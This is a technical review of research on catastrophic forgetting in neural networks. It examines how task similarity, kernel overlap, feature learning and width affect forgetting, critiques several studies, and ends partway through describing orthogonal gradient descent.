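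The Split CIFAR result better supports computing the features at w_A, as Hidekel and Raviv do, than at w₀, because most of the kernel's change from initialization had happened by the end of the first task. But a constant distance from the initial kernel doesn't prove that the kernel stopped changing, since it could have changed without getting closer to the initial kernel or farther from it.

These measurements come from networks trained with Doan and colleagues' own projection method, which blocks updates along the strongest tangent directions of earlier tasks. Plain gradient descent doesn't have this restriction and may change the kernel more. Their plot of forgetting against overlap used Rotated MNIST, which belongs to the family of benchmarks on which the kernel kept changing.

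### A dial between lazy training and feature learning

In 2025, Graldi and colleagues varied the amount of feature learning directly. They divided the network's output by γ₀√N, where N is the width, and multiplied the learning rate by γ₀²N. A γ₀ close to zero enlarges the output and makes training lazy, as a large constant α does in the work of Chizat and colleagues. The learning-rate factor keeps the outputs changing at a comparable speed as γ₀ and N vary. At γ₀ = 1, the features change substantially however wide the network is.

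For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they derived equations for the whole course of training on a sequence of tasks. The input to each hidden unit equals its starting value plus γ₀ times a term that accumulates during training. When γ₀ is zero, the input stays at its starting value and the equations reduce to the lazy theory. The computation needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of both the number of examples and the number of training steps, so they tested the equations on only 30 MNIST digits and two tasks. Forgetting in finite networks approached the theoretical values as width increased.

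The larger experiments used residual networks on Split CIFAR-10, with five tasks and a separate readout for each. Up to a γ₀ of about 0.1, the hidden features, as measured by CKA, barely changed during later tasks, and the relative drop in accuracy was small. Above that value, both the feature change and the accuracy drop rose steeply. Very lazy networks forgot little but also learned each task less well, and the lowest final error came at a γ₀ of about 0.1. The best value was the same at every width tested, so it could be found on a narrow network and reused on a wide one.

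The rise may be steep partly because of the learning rate. Graldi and colleagues note that their scaling suits the lazy regime but probably makes the rate too high when γ₀ is large, and that this might trigger the sudden change.

### Similar tasks keep the network lazier

On Permuted MNIST, Graldi and colleagues defined task similarity as the fraction of pixels that stay in place, rather than as a correlation between the tasks' labelling rules. When the tasks were more similar, the features changed less at any given γ₀, and forgetting rose sharply only at a larger γ₀. The best γ₀ also moved towards 1.

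The fixed-kernel approximation is more accurate for similar tasks, because learning task B then changes the features less. This makes it difficult to compare similar and dissimilar tasks using a fixed kernel, since the forecast error also varies with similarity. Graldi and colleagues point out that the lazy assumption "does not hold equally for all datasets and benchmarks".

Graldi and colleagues also varied the number of classes per task on Split TinyImageNet, reasoning that tasks with more classes overlap more. With two classes per task, forgetting increased with feature learning, as on Split CIFAR-10. With 40 classes per task, forgetting rose with γ₀ at first and then fell, and the final error was lowest at γ₀ = 1. Above a certain γ₀, these networks' features changed during the first task but hardly changed during later ones. They call this a "pretraining effect" because the first task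 seems to provide features that later tasks can use unchanged.

A first task with 40 classes also has more data and more variety than one with two, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of a better starting point. Either way, a network can learn features on task A and then train almost lazily on task B. For such a network, an overlap matrix computed at w_A may work well even though one computed at w₀ would not.

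### When a wider network forgets less

Earlier findings on network width seemed to conflict. According to Graldi and colleagues, Mirzadeh and co-authors found in 2022 that wider networks forget less, but Wenger and co-authors found in 2023 that this advantage disappears with longer training.

Graldi and colleagues trace the conflict to how the network is scaled. Under the standard scaling, wider networks are lazier, and forgetting on Split CIFAR-10 fell as width increased. When they kept the amount of feature learning constant at γ₀ = 1, width did not affect forgetting. Longer training changed the features of standard networks more, which removed much of the benefit of width and explains the 2023 result.

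Width reduces forgetting mainly by keeping the features from changing. However, more width reduced forgetting further even in networks that were already lazy, with γ₀ below the transition. It also helped on TinyImageNet with 40 classes per task, where the features had largely stopped changing after the first task.

### What a fixed kernel guarantees

In October 2025, Taheri and colleagues proved explicit limits on forgetting for gradient descent in the kernel regime, where the features stay fixed. They train only the hidden weights of a network with one hidden layer of N units, each of which squares its input. Each task has four clusters of points, centred on two perpendicular directions and their opposites. One pair of opposite clusters has the label +1 and the other −1, so no straight boundary can separate the classes. The cluster centres of different tasks are also perpendicular.

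For J tasks with n examples each, d input dimensions, step size η and T steps per task, the rise in task A's training loss is at most of order

ηT√(J−1)/(d√n) + ηT√(J−1)/(d² polylog d) + η²T²J²/√N,

where polylog d is a power of log d, and the bound omits constants and some other logarithmic factors.

Only the last term depends on width, so an infinitely wide network can still forget. Even with a fixed kernel, training on one task can change the outputs on another. In this network the kernel is close to (x·x′)², and training on task B changes the output on an input x_A by about ηT times the average of y_B (x_A·x_B)² over task B's examples. When the tasks' centres are perpendicular, only noise contributes to x_A·x_B, and examples with opposite labels largely cancel. More examples from task B make the cancellation more complete, which reduces forgetting of task A.

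Experiments showed the same pattern on MNIST. With 50 examples of the digits 0 and 1 in task A, increasing the number of examples of 2 and 3 in task B generally reduced the rise in task A's loss. In simulations with three tasks, raising the width from 100 to 1,000 helped, but raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference.

The guarantee requires far wider networks, with a width of order d⁸J⁴, which is about 10¹⁷ hidden units for 100 input dimensions and two tasks. It also covers only perpendicular tasks, so it does not describe how forgetting changes as tasks become more alike. Taheri and colleagues expect extra terms for the interaction between tasks if the centres overlap.

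They also considered adding the penalty ½λ‖w − w_A‖² during task B, to hold the weights near their old values. In their setting, the loss has a constant slope throughout training and the features are fixed, so every step on task B has the same gradient g. After T steps the weights have moved by

w_B − w_A = −η α_T g, where α_T = (1 − (1 − ηλ)^T)/(ηλ).

Without the penalty, the weights would have moved by −ηTg, in the same direction as with it. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, for example, 50 penalised steps move the weights about as far as 10 unpenalised ones. The penalty reduces the drift on task A and the progress on task B by the same factor, so a smaller learning rate would work just as well.

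With squared loss the equivalence is not exact, because the gradient shrinks as the errors do.

### Three regimes with separate readouts

Shan and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which limited width forces the features to change. They summarise each pair of tasks with a few "order parameters", a term from physics for numbers that capture the state of a large system. Three of them describe networks with a shared readout. Let H_A contain the last hidden layer's activations on task A's inputs, with one row per input, and let Π_A be the projection onto the subspace that those rows span. The vector z_A is the shortest readout that fits task A alone, rescaled by the size of the targets. With the same definitions for task B and n examples per task,

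γ_feature = tr(Π_A Π_B)/n,

γ_RF = z_Bᵀ M z_B,

γ_rule = z_Bᵀ M z_A,

where M = (Π_B H_Aᵀ H_A Π_B + Π_A H_Bᵀ H_B Π_A)/(2N). The matrix M keeps only the directions that matter to both tasks. As described earlier, the error on task A after training on task B is 2(γ_RF − γ_rule), and γ_feature, the mean squared cosine, has no effect on it.

These results assume infinite width, where the hidden features hardly change. Shan and colleagues note that the results agree with the kernel theory of Doan and colleagues when the penalty on weight changes is very strong. The results therefore refine the overlap account but do not test it outside the lazy regime.

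They also show that results for two tasks may not carry over to long sequences. After t tasks, forgetting of the first was close to

F_max (1 − e^(−(t−1)/τ)).

Among tasks with little immediate conflict, those that shared more relevant features had a smaller τ, so forgetting built up quickly and then levelled off. Less similar tasks had a larger τ. If two sequences have the same forgetting after the second task, one with τ = 2 eventually reaches about 2.5 times that amount and one with τ = 10 about 10.5 times, so the less similar sequence can end up with much more forgetting.

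In this theory, adding layers makes different tasks' features less alike and reduces forgetting after two tasks. Graldi and colleagues found that adding layers increased forgetting in networks with the standard scaling, where extra depth makes the features change more. When they used a scaling that cancels this extra change, depth made little difference to forgetting. The two results are compatible if depth lowers the initial overlap but also makes the kernel less stable.

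When each task has its own readout, everything depends on the load, the number of training examples per task divided by the number of hidden units. Below a load of 1, a new readout can fit task B without any change to the hidden weights. Above 1, the hidden weights must change. A fourth order parameter then determines what happens:

γ_sim = γ_feature + cos(z_A, z_B) − z_Aᵀ Π_B z_A / ‖z_A‖².

γ_sim is 1 for identical tasks, about 0 for unrelated tasks and −1 for tasks with the same inputs but opposite labels. When γ_sim is positive and training very strongly penalizes changes to the hidden weights, the theory predicts three regimes.

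| Load | Forgetting of task A | Test error on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | Finite, but very large near 1 |
| Between 1 and 1/γ_sim² | None | Unbounded |
| Above 1/γ_sim² | Some | Finite |

The middle regime is the failure to generalise mentioned earlier. In this regime, the hidden features change only in ways that do not affect the output of task A's readout. If γ_sim is negative, the regime extends to every load above 1.

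On permuted MNIST with a permutation ratio of 15%, γ_sim is 0.56 and the upper boundary is at a load of about 3.2. With 3,000 examples per task, a network of 500 hidden units would forget some of task A but learn task B. One with 1,500 units would forget nothing but fail to generalise on task B, and one with 6,000 would avoid both problems. Widening a network therefore does not necessarily bring steady improvement.

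At a load of 4, forgetting appears only if γ_sim is above 0.5. Less similar tasks avoid forgetting only because the network never learns task B properly, so this result only appears to support the claim that similar tasks interfere more. Shan and colleagues derived the transitions for two tasks and one hidden layer by averaging over possible solutions instead of following gradient descent. Networks trained by gradient descent showed the same qualitative behaviour. With a weaker penalty, the network learned both tasks reasonably well, but with some forgetting.

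### Re-using a hidden unit or activating a new one

In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) looked at which hidden units change. They used the simplest teacher-student model from the 2021 work, in which a student with two hidden units forgets most when task similarity is intermediate.

After task A, one of the student's units closely matched the first teacher, and the other was almost inactive. What happened next depended on how similar the second teacher was:

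- With identical teachers, the student re-used the trained unit. The unit moved briefly, then returned to its old position.
- With perpendicular teachers, the inactive unit learned task B, and the trained unit stayed nearly in place.
- With intermediate similarity, the student used both. The trained unit partly matched task B already, so gradient descent adjusted it, and this damaged task A.

Immediately after the switch, the trained unit moved faster when the teachers were more similar, and the inactive unit grew faster when they were less similar. Complete re-use did less damage as similarity rose. Forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity because re-use does little damage when similarity is high and is rare when similarity is low. Overlap and residual combine in much the same way in the lazy regime.

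There is an important difference, however. Let a_l and b_l be the readout weights of hidden unit l for tasks A and B. Apart from a constant, the kernel between an input x from task A and an input x′ from task B is

(x·x′) Σ_l a_l b_l g′_l(x) g′_l(x′),

where g′_l is the slope of the unit's activation function at that input. At the switch, the weights b_l are untrained, and both tasks draw inputs from the same distribution. The kernel is therefore the same whichever teacher comes next, and overlap measured at that point can't distinguish the mildest case from the worst. If the student then re-uses the trained unit, that unit's b_l grows, and so does the overlap. Here the overlap that causes forgetting is largely a product of training on task B.

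A June 2026 experiment also suggests that labels can shape overlap during training. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, trained recurrent networks to place plants on a circular dial. Task B always used new plants, while its rule was the same as task A's, slightly different or very different. When small initial weights encouraged feature learning, a network with a separate module for each task developed hidden-state subspaces that overlapped for similar rules and separated for dissimilar ones. A single network did not develop this graded pattern. With large initial weights, the two designs behaved alike. Overlap between hidden-state subspaces is only indirect evidence about tangent features.

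In their 2022 study, Lee and colleagues also tested the idea on images. They trained two-layer networks on a two-class task from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, then on blends of that task with another. They measured a unit's importance by how much the test error rose when they silenced it. Performance on the first task depended mostly on one or two units, and the more similar the tasks were, the more these units generally overlapped with the ones important for the second task. But blending changed both the images and the labels, and even the unblended tasks shared basic features such as edges. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in other networks the trade-off may involve groups of units instead of single ones.

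Changes to the training method further supported this explanation. A strong elastic weight consolidation penalty, which penalizes changes to the trained unit, pushed the student towards using the inactive unit instead. At the strongest setting, forgetting followed nearly the same course at every level of teacher similarity except when the teachers were identical. Mixing examples of task A into training on task B worked very well for identical or perpendicular teachers but poorly for teachers of intermediate similarity. In those intermediate cases, the student did better on both tasks if it restarted from random weights and trained on the mixture.

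### Where the overlap account can be trusted

The account is most credible when only the readout trains, because the features are then fixed by design. When all layers train, it is most credible for a wide network with the standard scaling, a short period of training on task B, and tangent features computed at w_A. A varied first task also helps if later tasks can use the features learned on it unchanged. Researchers can test the assumption that the features stay fixed by recomputing K_AB after training on task B. If K_AB has changed a lot, the earlier overlap did not describe the training that followed.

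The fixed-kernel theory becomes less reliable over several tasks, as the output patterns most vulnerable to forgetting rotate. It is least reliable when the network has a new readout and must learn new features, because task B's labels then help determine which features the tasks will share. In Graldi and colleagues' experiments on Split CIFAR-10, forgetting was severe mainly when the features changed, so the theory would be most accurate for the networks that forgot least. The theory is better suited to tasks with a shared readout, where even a lazy network can forget a great deal if familiar inputs must be mapped to new outputs.

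## What happens to forgetting when experimenters vary task similarity?

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu varied the similarity of image-classification tasks, and two of their experiments showed opposite effects on forgetting. Both used CIFAR-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes.

In the first experiment, a network learned to tell apart two classes of the same kind, such as deer and dogs. It then learned either two more animals (cats and horses) or two vehicles (planes and cars). The network forgot less when the second pair resembled the first.

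In the second experiment, a network learned deer, dogs, ships and trucks together, and then learned cats and horses. This time the network forgot the deer and dogs, which resemble the new classes, more than the ships and trucks. Both patterns held in three image classifier designs, except that trucks behaved like an animal class in one of them.

The two experiments measure slightly different things. The first compares two different second tasks, while the second compares classes within the first task, using the share of each class's images that the network still labels correctly. If a network stops labelling images as deer, it has to label them as something else, so the share for trucks can drop less than it otherwise would because the network now labels more images as trucks.

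### The frozen-feature model

To explain the puzzle, Ramasesh and colleagues used a model in which the features freeze after task A and only the readout trains on task B. They based this on finding that the layers nearest the output changed most during task B. Resetting those layers to their earlier values also recovered much of the lost accuracy. In one network, accuracy on task A fell from 77% to 59%, but a new linear classifier fitted to the network's internal activations reached 76%, so most of the useful information had survived.

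Let g(x) be the frozen features of an input. The kernel is then Θ(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′), which is the readout's part of the neural tangent kernel. Their lemma bounds Δf(x), the change in the output on an old input x after one training step on task B:

|Δf(x)| ≤ η ‖Θ(x, X_B)‖ · ‖∂L/∂f‖.

Here Θ(x, X_B) contains the kernel values between x and task B's inputs, and ∂L/∂f contains the loss derivatives on those inputs. With squared loss, the derivatives at the start of task B are the negative of the residual. The lemma therefore limits the first step by the product of an overlap and a residual, much as the bound of Doan and colleagues limits the whole drift.

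Suppose an old image has kernel values of 0.3 and 0.4 with two new images. If the residuals on the new images are 0.6 and 0.8, one step changes the old output by 0.5η, which equals the bound. If the residuals are 0.8 and −0.6, the bound is the same, but the two contributions cancel and the old output does not change.

Ramasesh and colleagues note that forgetting is low both when the features do not overlap and when the tasks are identical, so any serious forgetting must happen in between. The lemma does not establish where forgetting peaks, or that it has only one peak.

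They attribute this puzzling result to what the network learns in the first task. Learning only to separate deer from dogs doesn't require a network to represent animals and vehicles differently. Both second tasks then overlap with the first, and the less similar one causes more forgetting. Learning deer, dogs, ships and trucks together does require the network to separate animals from vehicles, so new animals overlap little with the old vehicles, which are mostly remembered.

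This explanation is plausible, but it can fit either result. If forgetting rises with similarity, the tasks can be placed before the peak in forgetting, and if it falls, they can be placed past it. Testing the explanation requires an experiment that deliberately changes the overlap.

### Changing the overlap deliberately

Ramasesh and colleagues first tried to make the network represent unfamiliar images differently from the first pair of classes. While it learned that pair, they added a third category called "other", which contained images from the CIFAR-10 classes that belonged to neither task. The network never saw the second task's images at this stage, but the added category still reduced forgetting, as the explanation predicts.

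They also changed the overlap directly in the frozen-feature model. Task A was to tell cars from planes, and task B was to tell cats from horses. They rotated task B's features by up to 90 degrees while keeping the labels the same. At 90 degrees, the features were nearly perpendicular to task A's. Large rotations minimized forgetting, even though the readout weights still changed considerably.

The rotation experiment is good evidence for Doan and colleagues' claim within the lazy regime, since less overlap led to less forgetting. But it starts from two different tasks that share an output layer, so it does not test what happens as task B becomes identical to task A.

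A third experiment covered that part too. Ramasesh and colleagues blended each training example for task B from a new example (x_new, y_new) and one of task A's (x_old, y_old):

x = λ x_new + (1 − λ) x_old and y = λ y_new + (1 − λ) y_old.

The network repeats task A at λ = 0 and learns only the new task at λ = 1. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate values of λ.

The blend changes the images and the answers together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributes to forgetting. The researchers also included the "other" category in the first task so that the network would separate animals from vehicles. Including it probably lowered forgetting at λ = 1. Without it, forgetting might have kept rising as the tasks became less similar, as in their experiment with pairs of classes.

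A further test changed the images but not the categories. A network learned to sort CIFAR-100 images into six broad groups, three of animals and three of objects. The second stage of training used different species in two of the animal groups; for example, possums and raccoons replaced foxes and porcupines. Of the other four groups, large carnivores, the only animals, lost the most accuracy.

When each task has its own readout, the change in output in the frozen-feature model is also multiplied by the inner product of the two readouts. Ramasesh and colleagues also found that training only the new readout for up to five epochs, before training all layers together, reduced forgetting. Training the readout first shrinks the large residual that an untrained readout produces.

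### Sharing fewer classes

In the October 2026 experiment from *Formalizing Forgetting*, a fully connected network trained on six tasks in a row, using each training example only once. The sixth task shared all, some or none of its classes with the first.

The table shows the average percentage-point change in accuracy on earlier tasks, from when the network learned each task to the end of training. A negative number means forgetting. On permuted MNIST, dissimilarity is the share of pixel positions that differ from the first task's arrangement.

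| Dissimilarity of the last task | Split CIFAR-100 | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −22.4 | +0.6 |
| 40% | −23.7 | −4.5 |
| 100% | −26.5 | −5.5 |

Forgetting increased on both benchmarks as the tasks became less similar. The changes are averages over several earlier tasks, but the experiments mainly varied how similar the last task was to the first, so the effect on the first task alone may be considerably larger.

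However, by the time the last task begins, training on four other tasks has already made the network forget some of the first. If the last task has the same classes as the first, training on it teaches them again. Low forgetting at 0% dissimilarity may therefore occur because the network relearned the first task, rather than because similar tasks interfere less.

Repair is probably not the whole explanation. In a companion experiment, the researchers moved a near-repeat of the first task, with the same classes but new images, from second place to last. On Split CIFAR-100, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks fell slightly, from +2.0 to −0.5 points, even though the later position should have helped the first task most if repair were the only factor.

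The amount of data mattered more than similarity. When the number of examples per task rose from 1,500 to 5,000, the average change on permuted MNIST went from +3.0 to −15.6 points. Comparing similar and dissimilar tasks could therefore be misleading if one group has much more data than the other.

The permuted MNIST result also differs from that of Goldfarb and colleagues, who found the most forgetting when the shuffled square covered between a third and three quarters of the image. A dissimilarity of 40% falls within that range but caused less forgetting than 100%. The two scales may not match, because a central square contains most of the ink in a digit and the pixels elsewhere are mostly blank. The newer experiment also used only three levels of dissimilarity, so there could be a peak between 40% and 100%.

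### Keeping the inputs and changing the answers

Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, varied task similarity by changing only the target outputs. The networks are simulated electrical circuits in which gradient descent adjusts the conductance of each connection. Two nodes receive input voltages, and the voltage at a third node is the output.

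Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). Task B has the same inputs but requires outputs of α and 1 − α. The tasks are identical at α = 1 and opposite at α = 0. Forgetting, measured as the rise in task A's loss, was zero or slightly negative for identical tasks and increased steadily as α decreased towards 0.

This result follows from Kirchhoff's laws, which make the circuit's output a weighted average of the two fixed input voltages, with weight p on the first and 1 − p on the second. The network's behaviour on these tasks therefore depends only on p, however many connections it has. The loss is (1 − p)² on task A and p² on the reversed task.

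Ibrahim's figures fit this exactly. In one run, training on task A left a loss of 0.081, which means that p was about 0.715. This predicts a loss of 0.51 on the reversed task, which matches the measured loss. Training on the reversed task then reduced its loss to 0.088, which means that p had fallen to about 0.30. This predicts a loss of 0.49 on task A, again matching the measured loss.

Since only p matters, the tangent features of both inputs lie along the same line, and the overlap is complete for every version of task B. If training on task B converges, p ends at α and task A's loss ends at (1 − α)². The steady rise in forgetting comes entirely from the residual.

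Ibrahim also drew random targets y₁ and y₂ for task B's two inputs. Forgetting had a correlation of −0.935 with the contrast y₁ − y₂. This again follows from the circuit, since the value of p that best fits the two targets is (1 + y₁ − y₂)/2. The initial cosine between the loss gradients was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.691. Because training adjusts only one number, this cosine can only be +1 or −1, so it gives the direction p will move but not how far.

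Ibrahim correctly concludes that forgetting is strongest when task B reverses the order of the outputs, but there is no threshold at the point of reversal. The final loss on task A rises smoothly from 0.06 at a contrast of 0.5 to 0.25 at 0 and 0.56 at −0.5.

Longer training increased forgetting because the networks learned task B more completely. In 40-node networks with reversed tasks, forgetting was 0.21 after 300 steps per task, 0.52 after 1,000 and 0.78 after 3,000. Over the same range, task B's final loss fell from 0.20 to 0.01. Experimenters who compare similar and dissimilar tasks therefore need to check that the network learned both versions of task B equally well.

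### A null result in reinforcement learning

In the master's thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, posted publicly in August 2026, Graham (2023) found no significant independent effect of task similarity. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Graham's agent had to cross a network of linked nodes in as few steps as possible, then trained on a slightly altered network and was retested on the original.

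The agent stored its estimates in a table, with one entry for each combination of position and action. It used no neural network, so training on one combination did not directly change its estimate for any other. Forgetting could occur only because both tasks used many of the same entries.

To alter the network, Graham moved the points that determined its layout:

x_α = cos(πα/2) x₀ + sin(πα/2) x₁,

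where x₀ is the original set of positions, x₁ is an unrelated random set, and α is between 0 and 0.25. At α = 0.25, the new positions still have a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones. The experiment therefore covers only a narrow range of similarity, although small movements can sometimes change which nodes connect.

In the two smaller network sizes, average forgetting was highest for the most similar tasks, fell to about half that level at intermediate similarity, and rose again for the least similar tasks. In the largest size, it showed no trend. The smaller networks therefore showed a dip at intermediate similarity rather than a peak, but few task pairs were at either end of the range, and the results varied widely, with some agents needing thousands of extra steps.

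Graham may also have missed a relationship between similarity and forgetting because of how they were measured. Graham defined forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps, so finding a shorter route after the second task also counted as forgetting. The similarity measure used the positions of nodes and the areas of the regions around them, but the agent's task depended only on which nodes were connected. The null result is therefore weak evidence that similarity does not matter, and we can infer little from it about neural networks.

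### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, appears to contradict the overlap claim directly. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. It freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, written as the product of two thin matrices. Steele proposes the law

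forgetting = a sin²θ₁ + b,

where θ₁ is the first principal angle between the two tasks' subspaces of loss gradients. The fitted value of a is positive, so forgetting increases as the subspaces separate.

The main evidence comes from synthetic tasks, in which Steele set the angles directly. The correlation between forgetting and sin²θ₁ was 0.994, with fitted values of 1.93 for a and −0.07 for b. But these values do not fit real tasks. With them, the law predicts forgetting of 1.38 on Split CIFAR-100, where the average angle was about 60 degrees. An accuracy drop cannot exceed 1, and the actual drops were between 0.09 and 0.14.

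The direction of the effect does not generalize either. On Split CIFAR-100, the correlation between angle and forgetting was −0.507, so forgetting tended to be greater for task pairs with more overlap, as Doan and colleagues would expect. This is weak evidence for their claim, because Steele had only eight to ten task pairs, and a correlation of this size in so small a sample is compatible with no relationship. The angles also ranged only from 45 to 71 degrees, so the experiment did not test nearly identical or nearly perpendicular tasks.

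Steele attributes the negative correlation to task difficulty, arguing that tasks at small angles transfer more easily and so cause less forgetting. But that would produce a positive correlation between angle and forgetting, not a negative one. A separate analysis by layer gave a positive correlation of 0.525, but it uses the same few task pairs for every layer, so it adds much less independent evidence than the number of layers suggests.

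The mathematical argument does not support the law's sign. Steele first derives a bound of the form

‖∇L_A‖ ‖w_B − w_A‖ cos θ₁ + ½ β ‖w_B − w_A‖²,

where β limits the curvature of the loss. This bound falls as the angle grows. The next line replaces it with an expression that contains sin²θ₁ and rises with the angle, and no step in the proof justifies the change. Steele acknowledges that the sign comes from fitting the data, and suggests that more diverse tasks were also harder and easier to forget. That might explain a positive sign on real tasks, but not in synthetic tests that were supposed to control for such differences.

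The synthetic result may have arisen because turning a task's gradient subspace also moved its solution further from the other task's. Forgetting would then grow with the distance between the solutions, as it does in the linear model of Lin and colleagues. In that case, conflict between the solutions would explain the result, rather than overlap between the subspaces.

Other studies of language models measure similarity without systematically varying it. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (January 2026) trained models on the benchmark questions they had answered incorrectly, then retested them on the ones they had answered correctly. Forgetting was severe even though the old and new questions were of the same kind. Qwen2.5 1.5B learned 27% of the new medical questions and forgot 46% of the old ones.

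The strongly opposed gradients described earlier were associated with more forgetting in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, though the size of the difference varied. On the medical questions, LLaMA 3.2 3B forgot 32 questions in the strongly opposed group and 28 in the weakly opposed group. The researchers ranked questions by the inner product of the gradients, which depends on their length as well as their direction. A question that the model barely answers correctly has a long gradient and is easily forgotten, so the ranking may partly reflect how close the model already was to answering each question wrongly.

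*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested a different predictor of forgetting, which is how far fine-tuning moves the model's predictions on the new data. Shenfeld and colleagues had reported in 2025 that this was the best predictor for a simple network. They measured it by the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. In kernel terms, it is closer to the size of the correction on task B than to the overlap between tasks.

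The newer study tested the idea on two language models with seven and eight billion parameters. On one set of new material, a larger KL divergence was correlated with more forgetting of mathematics and instruction-following. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation used only six data points, so neither sign is reliable. Still, mixed signs would be unsurprising, because a large correction on task B need not affect task A if the two tasks share few features.

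Tasks can also interfere with each other without any change to the model's weights. In *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (May 2026), including examples from earlier tasks in the prompt reduced error on the current task when the tasks had similar labelling rules, and increased it when the rules were far apart. The paper argues that the labelling rules of varied language tasks are usually nearly perpendicular, so interference should be common. This does not contradict the overlap claim, because the angle here is between labelling rules, not tangent features.

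### Similarity and forgetting in people

Psychologists proposed that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity long before researchers studied this in neural networks. Loterre's *Skaggs-Robinson hypothesis*, an entry in a database of scientific terms, traces the idea to papers by Skaggs in 1925 and Robinson in 1927. According to the hypothesis, people who learn two sets of material in sequence remember the first best when the second is nearly identical to it and worst when the two are moderately similar. When the two are very different, memory for the first falls in between.

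The last part differs from the theory for heavily overparameterized linear models, in which completely unrelated tasks cause no more forgetting than identical ones. The evidence for the full curve was incomplete for decades. Rowe (1955) noted that several studies had found parts of it, but no single experiment had shown all of it.

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to about 300 people and to a matching neural network for each person. The learners placed six plants on a circular dial, once for summer and once for winter. In task A, a fixed rotation, such as 120 degrees, separated each plant's two positions. Task B used six new plants and a rotation that was either the same as in task A or different by 30 or 180 degrees. The learners then returned to task A.

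The networks used task B's rule on task A's plants when the two rules differed by 30 degrees, but went back to the correct rule when the difference was 180 degrees. People showed the same pattern, but more weakly. They were more likely to use the wrong rule in the 30-degree group (95% confidence interval for the difference: 8 to 31 percentage points). When the rules were identical, there was no wrong rule to use, and performance on task A changed little.

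The measure counts how often learners used the wrong rule, not how far their answers were from the correct position. Using the wrong rule causes an error of 30 degrees in one group and 180 in the other, so a person in the 180-degree group would have the same average error if they made the mistake only a sixth as often. The result would therefore differ on a measure like squared drift.

Holton and colleagues attribute the networks' results to the features the networks learned. The networks reused the hidden-layer directions learned on task A when the rules were similar, but developed separate directions when the rules were very different. As in the 2022 teacher-student study by Lee and colleagues, overlap measured when the task switched would not have distinguished the two conditions.

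People also varied within each group. Some applied one rule to all the plants, which helped them learn task B but led to more interference afterwards. Others learned each plant individually and had less interference but worse transfer. Networks with small initial weights, which encourage feature learning, behaved like the people who applied one rule, while networks with large initial weights, which encourage lazy training, behaved like those who learned the plants individually.

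Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025) found that similar structure between two tasks hindered people who practised them in alternation (*Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*). This effect is interference during learning, not forgetting of a task learned earlier.

### Which disagreements the knobs explain

The table covers the experiments that changed the tasks themselves and Steele's study of existing task pairs. In the last column, "rises" means that forgetting increases as the tasks become less similar, and "falls" means that it decreases.

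| Experiment | What varied | Range covered | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues, rotation | Overlap of frozen features | Natural overlap to almost none | Falls |
| Ramasesh and colleagues, blending | Images and labels together | Identical to a different kind of task | Peaks in the middle |
| *Formalizing Forgetting* | Shared classes or pixel positions | All to none, three levels | Rises |
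| Ibrahim | Answers to the same inputs | Identical to reversed | Rises |
| Graham | Layout of a network of nodes | Only fairly similar layouts | No clear trend |
| Steele, synthetic tasks | Angle between gradient subspaces | Set directly | Rises |
| Steele, Split CIFAR-100 | Existing task pairs | 45 to 71 degrees | Falls, but weak evidence |
| Holton and colleagues | Rule for new inputs | Identical, 30 and 180 degrees apart | Highest at 30 degrees |

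The rotation and resistor experiments give opposite curves because they change different factors in the drift. Rotating the features reduces forgetting by removing the overlap, while reversing the answers increases forgetting because it enlarges the residual and keeps the overlap complete. Blending the tasks changes both the overlap and the residual, which can produce a peak in forgetting. Hiratani varied features and answers separately in a single model and found the same pattern.

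The first task also matters because it affects how differently the network represents new classes. An experimenter who varies the classes can therefore end up on either side of the peak in forgetting without knowing it. Measuring the cross-task kernel just before training on task B would help determine which side, at least when the features stay fixed during that training.

The range of task similarity tested may explain why forgetting did not fall for the least similar tasks in *Formalizing Forgetting*. Photographs with no classes in common can still share edges, colours and textures, so even these tasks may have overlapped considerably. This explanation fits the result on permuted digits less well, since shuffling every pixel should remove most of the overlap. The single pass through the data and the four tasks in between are more likely reasons why that result differs from Goldfarb and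 colleagues' finding.

Steele's synthetic result remains unexplained, because the experiment varied the angle between the subspaces directly and still found more forgetting with less overlap. Repeating it with fixed labels and recording the residual at each angle would show whether the tasks' answers also became more different as the angle increased.

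## Does removing the overlap reduce forgetting?

The experiments so far changed the tasks. Researchers can also keep the tasks the same and change how the network learns task B, so that its weights don't move in directions that affect task A's outputs. If movement in those shared directions causes forgetting, the network should forget less. In 2021, Doan and colleagues found that this method reduced average forgetting on all four benchmarks they tested. On one of them, however, the network remembered the first task worse than it did with no protection against forgetting.

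### Orthogonal gradient descent

Most of this work builds on orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*. It has five steps:

1. After training on task A, compute the tangent feature ∇f(x; w_A) for a sample of task A's inputs. In a classifier, use the output for the correct class.
2. Convert these vectors into perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … that span the same directions, and store them.
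3. At each step of training on task B, compute the loss gradient g as usual and subtract its components along the stored vectors: g̃ = g − Σᵢ (vᵢᵀg) vᵢ.
4. Update the weights with g̃ instead of g.
5. After task B, add its tangent features to the memory before the next task.

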